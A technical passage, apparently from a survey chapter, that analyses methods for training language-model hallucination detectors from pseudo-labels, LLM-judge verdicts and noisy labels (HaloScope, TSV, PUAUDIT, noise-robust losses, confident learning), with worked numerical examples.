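PU risk estimators correct averages but don't determine whether a particular unchecked output is false. Pseudo-labeling instead means guessing a label for each output and training on the guesses as if a person had verified them. It works with any ordinary loss, and some pseudo-labeling methods need no confirmed set. However, the guesses must be right fairly often, and the mistakes must not all be in the same direction.

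### Guesses from the spread of activations

*HaloScope* describes a method of the same name that takes its guesses from the activations alone:

1. Run the language model over each question and its answer, and store the activation f of the last token at a chosen layer.
2. Subtract the average activation from every f, so that the cloud of points is centered on zero.
3. Find the direction v₁ along which the points spread out most, then the direction v₂ at right angles to it along which they spread out most, and so on up to k directions. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds them all and gives a number σ for each that grows with the spread.
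4. Score each output by its squared distance from the center along these directions:

   score = (1/k) · Σ σⱼ · (f · vⱼ)²

5. Label outputs above a threshold T "false" and the rest "true".
6. Train a small two-layer network to separate the two groups, and use it as the detector.

With the model LLaMA-2-7B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.786 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A classifier trained on the real labels got 0.810. The experiment is too noisy to measure a difference as small as 0.024. The test set had only about 200 questions, and when the researchers cut the unlabeled pool from 512 outputs to 500, the AUROC fell to 0.755, lower than the 0.761 they got with 200 outputs.

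If true and false outputs form two tight clusters, scoring outputs by their distance from the center picks out the smaller cluster, because the center lies closer to the larger one. Suppose the clusters are a distance Δ apart and 20% of the outputs are false. The false outputs are then 0.8Δ from the center and the true ones 0.2Δ, so the squared distances differ by a factor of 16. If half the outputs were false (π = 0.5), the two clusters would get equal scores, and if more than half were false, the true outputs would get the higher scores. A small model answering trick questions could well be wrong more than half the time, though a few labeled examples would be enough to detect that the scores were reversed.

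The clusters also have to lie along a direction of large spread, and they may not. In the earlier stream, 60% of 2,000 legal answers and 10% of 8,000 general answers are false. If the two topics are much farther apart in activation space than truth and falsehood are, v₁ will separate the topics. The legal answers are the minority, so they get the high scores, and the network learns to recognize legal questions. It would flag 1,200 of the 2,000 false answers and 800 of the 8,000 true ones, for an AUROC of 0.75. An AUROC in the 0.70s is therefore weak evidence that the top directions are closely related to truth.

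*HaloScope* contains some evidence for and against the assumption. Directions found on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, still gave an AUROC of 0.763 on TruthfulQA, which would be surprising if they reflected only the subject matter of the trivia. But the method worked best on middle layers, and summing the scores from all layers reduced the AUROC to 0.658. So the assumption seems to hold at some layers but not others, and the developer needs labels to find out which.

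Results on newer models are mixed. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* reports HaloScope scores on TruthfulQA of 0.706 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.813 with Qwen-2.5-7B. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on shared sets of answers. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, HaloScope averaged 0.606. Perplexity, which needs no training and measures only how improbable the answer's words were under the model, averaged 0.760, and a supervised probe called SAPLMA averaged 0.810. However, *OpenHalDet* may not have reproduced HaloScope faithfully, because by default it averages the activations over all the tokens of an answer, while the original method uses only the last token. It is unclear how much of the drop this explains.

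### Guesses from a few checked examples

The Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), introduced in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, starts from a few verified outputs of both kinds: 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other datasets. It doesn't take the model's activations as they come. Once an answer is complete, it adds the same vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, to every token's activation at one layer:

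h ← h + λv

The later layers process the altered activations and produce a final activation for the last token. Scaled to length 1, this is r. Each class has a prototype, μ_false or μ_true, which is a running average of the r of its members. An output's probability of being false depends on which prototype is nearer:

p = exp(κ · μ_false·r) / [exp(κ · μ_false·r) + exp(κ · μ_true·r)]

κ is fixed at 10 and controls how sharply p changes with the difference. Training adjusts only v, to minimize the cross-entropy on the verified examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, v has 4,096 numbers, about as many as a linear probe, but its effect passes through all the layers above it.

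Next the method guesses labels for the unchecked pool. The obvious guess is "false" wherever p is above 0.5, but a detector trained on 32 examples could easily call half the pool false when only a fifth of it is. TSV therefore fixes the share of "false" labels in advance, at w, and looks for the guesses that fit the detector best under that constraint. This is an optimal transport problem, meaning a search for the cheapest way to move a fixed amount of stuff to destinations with fixed capacities. The stuff here is outputs and the destinations are the two labels. If q is an output's guessed probability of being false, the method minimizes

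−Σ [q · log p + (1 − q) · log(1 − p)] − ε · Σ entropy(q)

subject to the average of q being w. The solution has a simple form:

log(q / (1 − q)) = (1/ε) · log(p / (1 − p)) + b

where b is whatever number makes the average come out right. The paper sets ε to 0.05, so the detector's log-odds are multiplied by 20. With b at zero, a p of 0.55 turns into a q of 0.98. In effect, the method ranks the pool by p and labels the top share w "false", with hesitation only near the boundary.

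The last step keeps the 128 outputs for which q and p agree most closely, measured by the cross-entropy between them, adds these to the verified examples and trains again. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B show what each ingredient contributes:

| Dataset | Verified examples only | With 128 pseudo-labels | With all real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
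| SciQ (science questions) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open (search queries) | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

Most of the performance comes from the steering vector and a few dozen verified labels. The pseudo-labels add 0.03 to 0.05. That is well over half the gain from labeling every output on TruthfulQA and NQ Open, and about half on TriviaQA.

Admitting more guessed labels gives the detector more training data, but a larger share of those labels are wrong. In the TruthfulQA tests reported in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, 98.4% of the 64 most confident pseudo-labels were right, as were 95.3% of the top 128. Accuracy fell to 89.8% and then 81.8% at the two larger settings. On TriviaQA, the detector's score dropped when more than 128 pseudo-labels were used, from 0.840 to 0.810 at the largest setting.

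At the smallest setting, every TriviaQA pseudo-label was correct, yet the AUROC was 0.783, lower than with no pseudo-labels. One likely reason is that the outputs a detector is most confident about are those it already classifies well, so adding them tilts the training set toward easy cases. This is the same blatant-and-subtle problem, except that the algorithm selects which hallucinations get a label.

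TSV estimates the class ratio w from the verified examples, which is fair if labels are missing completely at random, as the paper assumes. Even then, 32 examples give only a rough estimate. If 20% of outputs are false, the standard error is 0.07, and a developer could easily see 10 false outputs among the 32. TSV would then label 3,125 of the 10,000 outputs in the running example "false", when only 2,000 are.

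The exact ratio seems to matter little, because the borderline outputs that a wrong w mislabels rarely make it into the top 128. Assuming equal classes lowered performance by only 0.01 on TruthfulQA. Even choosing verified examples with the class ratio reversed reduced it by only about 0.02 there and 0.03 on SciQ. But these tests changed only the proportions of true and false examples, so they don't show what happens if checkers found only the blatant hallucinations, which would put μ_false in the wrong place from the start.

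### Labels for tuning and scoring

*HaloScope* uses 100 labeled questions to choose the layer, k and T, although it says it relies on no manual annotation. TSV also chooses its layer on 100 labeled questions, about three times the 32 it advertises for TruthfulQA. It tunes its other settings, such as λ and the learning rate, on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the same combination used for its headline result.

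All of this is legitimate, since the test questions are separate. But a developer with 100 verified outputs could also train a probe on them, and a "label-free" method should have to beat that probe. The 0.810 that HaloScope nearly matched is the wrong comparison for someone deciding how to use a small number of labels.

The labels used for scoring are also imperfect. Both papers mainly count an answer as truthful if BLEURT, a learned measure of text similarity, rates it above 0.5 against a reference answer. When *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* used GPT-4o's judgments instead, TSV's score on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.842 to 0.751, and HaloScope's fell from 0.706 to 0.633. TSV still beat its competitors, so the ranking is probably reliable even if the exact scores aren't.

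Other detectors' scores changed more when ROUGE-L replaced BLEURT. HaloScope fell from 0.786 to 0.742. A method that measures how similar several sampled answers are rose from 0.557 to 0.678. Another, based on how much the answers' meanings vary, fell from 0.622 to 0.470, which is worse than chance. These differences are larger than most of the improvements that papers in this area report.

### Guesses from the model's own confidence

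A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and these probabilities tend to be lower when it is making something up. Developers get them without extra work, so Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, asked whether they could replace correctness labels when teaching a model to abstain, or say "I'm not sure" instead of guessing.

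They measured confidence as the average log-probability of the n tokens in the model's answer:

confidence = (1/n) · Σ log p(token)

They then fine-tuned the model to say "I'm not sure" on its least confident questions and to repeat its own answer on the others. They trained a second version using correctness labels instead of confidence, teaching it to abstain on questions the original model had answered wrong. They tested six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 700 short factual questions, and a separate model judged the answers.

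The confidence signal alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.725 and 0.858. Fine-tuning on confidence worked about as well as fine-tuning with labels. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate fell from 44.5% to 14.9% when it was trained with labels and to 16.4% when it was trained on confidence. Training on confidence did slightly better for the other five models.

Asaria and colleagues rightly describe this as a failure to find a difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The confidence-trained Llama model answered only 38% of the questions, or about 266, so its error rate is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way. Qwen3-1.7B answered 8%, or about 56 questions. Its measured error rate was 28.6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 40%. The low answer rates are also a drawback, since the Llama model declined 62% of the questions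 although it had been wrong on fewer than half.

The signal misses errors that the model makes confidently. In the error analysis, the model answered 36% of all questions wrongly but too confidently for the signal to catch. (The threshold must have been more lenient than in the comparison above, where no model answered more than 38% of the questions.) Fine-tuning doesn't correct these errors and may entrench them, because when the model is confident, the training target is its own answer, whether right or wrong.

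Confidence can also supply pseudo-labels for a detector. Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, had Llama-3.1-8B reason step by step about whether a statement was true and then state a probability. They trained a small network to predict that probability from the activation at the end of the reasoning. Here is its accuracy on three datasets, along with the accuracy of simply asking the model to reason and decide, and that of the same network trained on real labels:

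| Dataset | Asking the model | Confidence pseudo-labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False (simple facts) | 87.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| HaluEval2 (ChatGPT answers) | 60.8% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| HELM (Wikipedia continuations) | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

Training on the model's confidence works nearly as well as training on real labels when the model knows the facts, but real labels add 6 to 9 points when it doesn't. This is a problem because hallucinations concentrate where the model doesn't know the facts. The HaluEval2 figures are also somewhat suspect, because on one of its five topics the networks trained with and without real labels both scored exactly 93.22%, as one would expect if they gave every statement the same label.

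### How wrong guesses reinforce themselves

A network trained on pseudo-labels can perform better or worse than the rule that produced them. In *HaloScope*, the trained network beat the raw score from step 4 on all four datasets. An example with the running numbers shows what determines which happens.

The detector that catches 95% of blatant hallucinations and 25% of subtle ones, and flags 10% of the true outputs, flags 2,000 outputs in total. This happens to match the true π of 0.20, and 1,200 of the flags are right. Suppose 600 of the 800 false alarms fall on a group of 1,000 true answers that contain unusual names. Suppose also that a network trained on these labels can tell the groups apart but not the outputs within a group. It will then give each output the average label of its group. Under TSV's fixed class ratio, relabeling the pool would then mark the top 2,000 outputs as "false".

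| Group | Outputs | First labeled "false" | Network's score | Relabeled "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant hallucinations | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 1,000 |
| True answers with unusual names | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 1,000 |
| Subtle hallucinations | 1,000 | 250 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Other true answers | 7,000 | 200 | 0.03 | 0 |

The number of wrong labels rises from 1,600 to 2,000. Worse, the new labels fit the groups perfectly, so another round of training would change nothing. A confidence filter wouldn't help, because the network now assigns full confidence to labels that are wrong for an entire group.

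If the same 800 false alarms had been spread evenly over the true outputs, the network would have scored true answers at 0.10 and subtle hallucinations at 0.25. The top 2,000 would then have been exactly the 2,000 hallucinations. The first labels were 84% accurate in both cases. Pseudo-label accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether retraining will help, because the network averages out errors scattered among similar outputs but learns errors concentrated in one kind of output.

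In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, the researchers flipped correct pseudo-labels for TruthfulQA until 25% were wrong, and the AUROC fell only from 0.842 to 0.813. TSV, the paper's method, reaches 0.809 without pseudo-labels, so the pseudo-labels stop being useful at about that error rate. But the flips were probably random, and random errors cancel out. A detector's own mistakes are not random, so a much lower rate of them could do as much harm.

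Some methods let the network argue with its labels. Srey and colleagues mix its current prediction into the training target, a technique known as soft bootstrapping, and combine this with symmetric cross-entropy, a loss meant to tolerate wrong labels:

target = β · pseudo-label + (1 − β) · prediction

If β is 0.8, the pseudo-label is 0.90 and the network predicts 0.30, the target becomes 0.78. This sounds as if the network could overrule a bad label, but with ordinary cross-entropy it mostly can't. When training treats the target as a fixed number, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw score is

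prediction − target = β · (prediction − pseudo-label)

so the network heads for the same pseudo-label as before, just more slowly. That can help if training stops before the network has memorized the isolated mistakes. It offers no protection when the mistakes cover a whole group, since the network learns those early.

Labels whose errors don't depend on the detector break the loop. In the example, a person who checked 200 random outputs from the 8,000 that the final round labeled "true" would find about 25 hallucinations, nearly all of them subtle. Another 50 checks among the outputs labeled "false" would show that only half of them are false. When few outputs can be checked, people often choose the ones the detector is uncertain about, but this would miss the problem entirely because by then the detector isn't uncertain about any of them.

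### Overturning a judge's verdicts

If an LLM judge has already labeled the unchecked outputs, the task is to decide which of its verdicts to reverse. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called PUAUDIT. In the paper, the judges pick the better of two responses, and the trusted labels are human preferences. People sometimes prefer a false answer, but the same idea could apply to a judge's true-or-false verdicts.

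The method needs no training:

1. Use an existing model as an encoder to turn each response into a vector. Subtract the loser's vector from the winner's and scale the result to length 1, which gives z. A person chose the winner in the checked comparisons, and the judge chose it in the unchecked ones.
2. Clean the checked set by discarding comparisons far from the center of their question type and then those whose z points away from the average direction. With the default settings, 49% remain.
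3. Spread one unit of mass evenly over the unchecked comparisons. Move a total amount m of it to the checked comparisons as cheaply as possible, where moving mass from j to i costs 1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ).
4. Reverse the judge's verdict on any comparison that sent less than half as much mass as the one that sent the most.

Step 3 is partial optimal transport, which leaves a share 1 − m of the mass unmoved. Ideally, the verdicts a person would agree with resemble the checked preferences and move first, so that only the judge's mistakes remain.

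How well PUAUDIT works depends heavily on the judge. For Mistral-7B, agreement with people rose on all six question types, by 8 to 26 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by up to 7 points on four types and fell by less than a point on the other two. For GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, it rose from 78% to 80% on a mixed sample. The largest gain, from 37.6% to 63.5% for Mistral on questions classed as "other", is less impressive than it looks. Because the comparisons exclude ties, reversing every one of Mistral's original verdicts would have given 62.4%.

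Llemma-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, had the largest drop in agreement, falling 11.9 points on math and logic questions, from 64.2% to 52.3%. The paper is inconsistent about the test conditions. Its main results attribute this drop to the ordinary test, but its appendix gives the same figures for a test in which the researchers added an irrelevant paragraph about pasta to the losing responses. For the ordinary test, the appendix instead reports gains of 10.7 points on programming, 0.9 on math and logic, and 9.0 on factual questions. The appendix is probably right, in which case the method failed under one of the distractions it is supposed to withstand.

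The choice of m matters more than anything else, because it nearly fixes how many verdicts the method reverses. In a test where the judge agreed with people 78.1% of the time, Zhang and colleagues varied it:

| m | Verdicts reversed | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 78.8% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 81.2% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 74.9% |
| 0.50 | 48% | 61.8% |

These figures imply that about two thirds of the reversals with m at 0.90 corrected a mistake, but only about a third of the additional ones at 0.70 did. Random reversals would have been right 22% of the time, so the transport does find mistakes, but it quickly runs out of obvious ones.

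The paper's main theorem doesn't rule this out. It proves that if right and wrong verdicts point in clearly different directions and m is no larger than the share of right ones, all the mass that moves comes from right verdicts, so the verdicts the method keeps are right. But if 78% of verdicts are right and m is 0.50, the method still reverses right verdicts that make up at least 28% of the total.

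Zhang and colleagues estimate m by holding out some of the human labels and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. This works in their experiments because they split the human-labeled data at random. But they motivate the method by noting that people check selectively, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose reviewers concentrate on difficult comparisons, where the judge is right only half the time. The developer would set m to 0.50, and according to the table, the judge's accuracy would fall from 78% to 62%. Measuring agreement also requires checked cases in which the judge was wrong. A developer with such cases has labeled examples of both correct and incorrect judgments, and could train an ordinary classifier to predict the judge's mistakes.

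Much of the remaining gain comes from the encoder. PUAUDIT gained an average of 4.5 points across four judges with its default encoder and 1.4 with a general-purpose one. With two other general-purpose encoders it lost 8 and 39 points, the latter because it reversed every verdict. The default encoder is a reward model, already trained on human preferences. Using the reward model alone to pick the winner is therefore worth trying before setting up the transport.

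## Wrong labels and losses that tolerate them

Several losses let a developer train on all of a judge's verdicts without first finding and reversing the wrong ones. Each loss relies on an assumption about which labels are wrong, so the pattern of the judge's errors matters as well as their number.

The judge in the running example gives 1,400 of the 10,000 outputs the wrong label. Several patterns could produce that total:

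- Uniform noise: every output has the same 14% chance of a wrong label. The judge would miss 280 of the 2,000 hallucinations and flag 1,120 of the 8,000 true outputs.
- Class-conditional noise: the chance depends only on the true class. The judge misses 30% of hallucinations and flags 10% of true outputs, which makes 600 and 800 errors.
- Instance-dependent noise: the chance depends on the particular output. The judge might miss 50 of the 1,000 blatant hallucinations and 550 of the 1,000 subtle ones.

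The last judge also misses 600 hallucinations in total, so an auditor can't distinguish instance-dependent noise from class-conditional noise using only recall and the false-positive rate.

### How judges and annotators err

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this "agreeableness bias", because a judge that accepted everything would still be right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

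Adding judges helped little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19% of the invalid items, and rejecting an item when at least four judges rejected it caught 31%. Every judge missed the same 26% of the invalid items (one figure caption gives 29%). If each judge had independently missed 80% of them, all 14 would have missed the same item only about 4% of the time. The errors therefore cluster on particular items, so the noise is instance-dependent. The task was code feedback rather than factual claims, and newer judges may be less prone to accepting invalid items.

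Some judges do not lean toward approval. In the table, "missed" is the share of false or invalid outputs that the labeler passed, and "wrongly flagged" is the share of good outputs that it rejected. The rates for Chen and colleagues' judge follow from its published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Labeler | Task | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in the running example | – | 30% | 10% |
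| Typical judge, Jain and colleagues | Feedback on code | Over 75% | Under 4% |
| Judge, Chen and colleagues | Answers based on documents | 18% | 29% |
| Model with web search, Obeso and colleagues | Errors planted in encyclopedia text | 19% | 16% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the 14 agreeable judges and also the strict judge used by Chen and colleagues, who prompted it to accept an answer only if the article supported every part of it. Error rates therefore depend on the model, prompt and task together, so a developer can't look them up for the model alone.

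The web-search labels come from Obeso and colleagues, who had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities in long answers and search for evidence on each. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. For a larger test, the researchers reworded Wikipedia passages, planted 904 errors and ran the same procedure, which found 729 of them. The model missed the other 175 because it failed to pick out the altered words as an entity.

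The false flags are a bigger concern. If a fifth of all entities were fabricated, these error rates would mean that 44% of the entities labeled "hallucinated" were real. Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated when the search finds too little information, so the false flags probably fall mostly on obscure facts. They caution that the procedure may do worse on real outputs than on Wikipedia facts, which are easy to look up.

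Judges do much better when they have a reference answer and the outputs are short. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *HaluNet* that their judge's labels matched the human majority vote on 94% of 284 answers, after excluding 16 that annotators had marked as ambiguous.

People also make clustered errors, apparently because some sentences mislead everyone. Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If their errors had been independent, agreement would have raised accuracy to 92% with two possible labels, and probably higher with the four they actually used.

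### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose for now that the noise is class-conditional and the developer knows both rates. Call the miss rate ρ_F (0.30 for the example judge) and the rate of wrongly flagged true outputs ρ_T (0.10). Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to build a loss that is right on average despite the errors. For an output that the judge labels "false", it is

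[(1 − ρ_T)·loss(g, +1) − ρ_F·loss(g, −1)] / (1 − ρ_F − ρ_T)

and for an output that the judge labels "true", it is

[(1 − ρ_F)·loss(g, −1) − ρ_T·loss(g, +1)] / (1 − ρ_F − ρ_T)

The divisor for the example judge is 0.6. A "false" label contributes 1.5·loss(g, +1) − 0.5·loss(g, −1), and a "true" label contributes 1.17·loss(g, −1) − 0.17·loss(g, +1). A hallucination gets the first of these 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The average is

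(1.05 − 0.05)·loss(g, +1) + (0.35 − 0.35)·loss(g, −1) = loss(g, +1)

which is what a correct label would have contributed. The same calculation works for true outputs.

The formulas reduce to the propensity-weighted risk with a constant propensity when ρ_T = 0 and ρ_F = 1 − c. PU learning under SCAR is therefore the special case in which the judge never flags a true output.

For cross-entropy, the correction amounts to changing the target. Write ỹ for the judge's label, 1 for "false" and 0 for "true". The usual loss with y replaced by

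(ỹ − ρ_T) / (1 − ρ_F − ρ_T)

gives the corrected loss. The targets become 1.5 and −0.17 instead of 1 and 0. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which earlier corrected the judge's overall flag rate, applied to one label at a time. The average target over the stream is 0.22 × 1.5 − 0.78 × 0.17 = 0.20, so at the minimum the detector's average score again equals π.

No score can reach 1.5, so the loss for an output labeled "false" keeps falling as g grows. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labeling of up to 4,097 outputs. On a training set that small, the corrected loss has no minimum, so the developer needs early stopping or a penalty on large weights.

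Forward correction, which Giorgio Patrini and colleagues proposed in 2017, avoids this problem. It leaves the labels alone and changes the prediction. The judge's behavior goes into a transition matrix:

| | Judge says "false" | Judge says "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Output is false | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Output is true | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the probe gives an output a probability p of being false, the judge should label it "false" with probability

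q = 0.70p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.60p

Training compares q with the judge's label, but the deployed detector reports p. Suppose the probe is 95% sure that an output is false and the judge has labeled it "true". Ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of −ln 0.05, or 3.0. With forward correction, q is 0.67 and the loss is −ln 0.33, or 1.1. This limits how much one wrong label can change the weights. However, the loss is no longer convex, even for a linear probe.

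A developer who knows the judge's error rates may not need either correction. A flexible enough probe trained on the judge's labels with plain cross-entropy learns q. Because q rises with p, the probe ranks outputs correctly, but its scores run from 0.10 to 0.70 instead of 0 to 1. An output with an even chance of being false scores 0.40, so the developer can lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.

None of these methods recovers the information lost to wrong labels. Class-conditional noise multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly one over the square of the divisor. For the example judge, that factor is 1/0.36, or about 2.8, so its 10,000 labels are worth about 3,600 verified ones. For a judge that misses 75% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 4% of true outputs, the factor is about 23.

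### Losses that need no error rates

Some losses tolerate wrong labels without being given the error rates. The clearest case is a symmetric loss, meaning one for which the losses for the two labels always add up to the same constant K:

loss(g, +1) + loss(g, −1) = K

The sigmoid loss from PU learning qualifies, with K = 1. Cross-entropy doesn't, because the loss for the rejected label has no upper limit.

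To see what symmetry buys, take one hallucination whose label is wrong with probability ρ_F. Its average loss is

(1 − ρ_F)·loss(g, +1) + ρ_F·loss(g, −1)

= (1 − ρ_F)·loss(g, +1) + ρ_F·[K − loss(g, +1)]

= (1 − 2ρ_F)·loss(g, +1) + ρ_F·K

The last term doesn't depend on the detector. True outputs work the same way with ρ_T, so the risk on noisy labels is

π(1 − 2ρ_F)·E_P[loss(g, +1)] + (1 − π)(1 − 2ρ_T)·E_N[loss(g, −1)] + constant

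The correct loss for each class is weighted by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the fraction of that class's labels that are wrong. Under uniform noise below 50%, the two weights are equal and positive, so the best detector is the same as with clean labels and can be trained without knowing ρ.

The example judge mislabels hallucinations more often than true outputs, so their weights are 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. Training therefore treats a missed hallucination as half as serious as a false alarm, and the detector flags an output only if its probability of being false is above two thirds. Counting every output labeled "false" 1.5 times would equalize the weights at 0.75, but calculating that factor requires the judge's error rates, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

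Training on unchecked outputs as if they were true is much worse. It labels 75% of hallucinations as true, so their weight is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Because this weight is negative, the risk falls when the detector misses a hallucination, and the best detector under a symmetric loss flags nothing, not even outputs that are certainly false. Counting each confirmed hallucination seven times would fix this by making the weights equal, but calculating that number requires the label frequency c. Judges as agreeable as those of Jain and colleagues also miss about three quarters or more of bad outputs, so a symmetric loss would fail on their labels for the same reason.

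Symmetric losses can also be slow to train, because an output on which the probe is confidently wrong has almost no effect on the weights. Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed a compromise in 2018, generalized cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − r^a) / a

Here r is the probability that the detector gives to the training label, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The loss approaches cross-entropy as a approaches 0, and it equals the sigmoid loss at a = 1. Its slope with respect to g is the slope of cross-entropy multiplied by r^a. With a = 0.7, a label that the detector gives a 5% probability produces a gradient 12% as large as it would under cross-entropy.

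Reducing the weight of hard examples in training helps when their labels are wrong. But if the output is a subtle hallucination that the judge labeled correctly and the detector hasn't yet learned to recognize, the reduction slows learning where the detector most needs it. The focal loss that Zavitsanos and Paliouras used instead concentrates training on hard examples. To get both benefits, a developer needs some way to tell hard examples from mislabeled ones.

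Symmetric cross-entropy, from Yisen Wang and colleagues in 2019, adds a second term in which label and prediction trade places:

loss = −[t ln p + (1 − t) ln(1 − p)] − φ·[p ln t + (1 − p) ln(1 − t)]

The target t is the label, p is the predicted probability, and φ sets the balance between the two terms. When the label is exactly 0 or 1, the second term contains ln 0, which implementations replace with a constant such as −4. For the label "false", the second term is then 4φ(1 − p), a multiple of the sigmoid loss. Despite its name, the combined loss isn't symmetric in the sense above, because it still contains cross-entropy.

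Srey and colleagues combined this loss with soft bootstrapping, which mixes the network's own prediction into the target. They say the second term guards against overconfidence in wrong targets. With a fixed soft target, though, that term is linear in p, so its minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1. In the earlier example, bootstrapping lowered a target from 0.90 to 0.78. This reduces the second term's slope toward 1 from 2.2φ to 1.3φ, so the term still pushes p toward the disputed label, but less strongly.

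### Removing suspected errors

Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues described in 2021, tries to find the wrong labels and delete them:

1. Split the labeled outputs into, say, five parts. Score each part with a probe trained on the other four, so that no probe scores an output whose label it has seen.
2. Compute the average probability of "false" among outputs labeled "false", and the average probability of "true" among outputs labeled "true". These are the two thresholds.
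3. Count an output as confidently false if its probability of "false" is above the first threshold, and as confidently true if its probability of "true" is above the second.
4. Remove every output whose label contradicts its confident class, and train again on the rest.

Suppose the example judge's errors are class-conditional and the activations separate true outputs from false ones perfectly. The probes learn a score of 0.70 for every hallucination and 0.10 for every true output. The threshold for "false" is (1,400 × 0.70 + 800 × 0.10)/2,200, or 0.48, and the threshold for "true" is 0.85. Every hallucination exceeds the first threshold with its score of 0.70, and every true output exceeds the second with a probability of 0.90 for "true". The method therefore finds all 1,400 wrong labels, and it does not require either error rate as an input.

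It is essential to score each output with a probe that hasn't seen its label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers until they had fitted nearly all their wrong labels. On a set of photographs with 40% of the labels wrong, the training loss then separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.76. The pattern of each example's gradient, meaning which weights the example would change and in what proportion, still gave 0.94 to 0.96.

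That method performed about as well as confident learning with a hundredth of the compute, because confident learning had to train four more networks. The advantage doesn't carry over to linear probes, since training four more of them takes almost no compute. Li and colleagues also discard the gradient's sign and overall size. A linear probe's gradient is (score − label)·h, so the label affects only its sign and size, and discarding both removes all information about the label.

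### The same error rates, unevenly spread

All of these results depend on label errors being unrelated to the particular output. Now suppose the judge has the same overall error rates, but its errors are concentrated in certain kinds of output. It catches 95% of blatant hallucinations and 45% of subtle ones. As in the pseudo-label example, 600 of its 800 false alarms fall on true answers with unusual names, and the probe can distinguish the four groups (blatant hallucinations, subtle hallucinations, true answers with unusual names and other true answers) but not the outputs within a group.

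| Group | Outputs | Judge says "false" | Score with plain cross-entropy | Score with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant hallucinations | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| True answers with unusual names | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Subtle hallucinations | 1,000 | 450 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Other true answers | 7,000 | 200 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Both versions rank true answers with unusual names above subtle hallucinations. Forward correction raises the score of those true answers from 0.60 to 0.83 because it attributes their missing "false" labels to the judge's average miss rate. The AUROC is still 0.94 because most true answers score low, but half of the 2,000 highest-scoring outputs are true.

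Confident learning does poorly here too. The thresholds are now 0.67 for "false" and 0.91 for "true". Subtle hallucinations and true answers with unusual names meet neither threshold, so the method skips them. It finds the 50 mislabeled blatant hallucinations and the 200 mislabeled ordinary answers, but leaves the other 1,150 errors in the training set.

As with pseudo-labels, the ranking would have been perfect if the same number of errors had been spread at random over all outputs.

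### What TRIVIA+ shows

Chen and colleagues built the TRIVIA+ dataset partly to find out how much realistic label errors matter. They took questions and documents from five existing datasets and collected answers from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model. They kept only the questions where the commercial model's answer had low word overlap with the reference, and the other two models answered those questions. Detectors' AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between levels of overlap, so this filter probably didn't make the errors much easier to find.

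Annotators marked each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and the strictest mark determined the label of the whole answer. In the first round, two people labeled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labeled it, and another two did so if there was still no clear majority. Chen and colleagues then dropped the weakest annotators, using a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates each person's error rates from patterns of agreement. Three people labeled each of the remaining answers, about two thirds of the total. The result was 2,101 supported answers and 1,123 hallucinated ones.

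Four further sets of labels contain deliberate or natural errors:

- Judge labels are the verdicts of a language model.
- Dissenting-worker labels pick an annotator at random and adopt all of that person's disagreements with the final labels, adding more annotators until enough labels are wrong.
- Dissenting-label errors replace final labels at random with votes that disagreed with them.
- Random flips reverse labels regardless of content.

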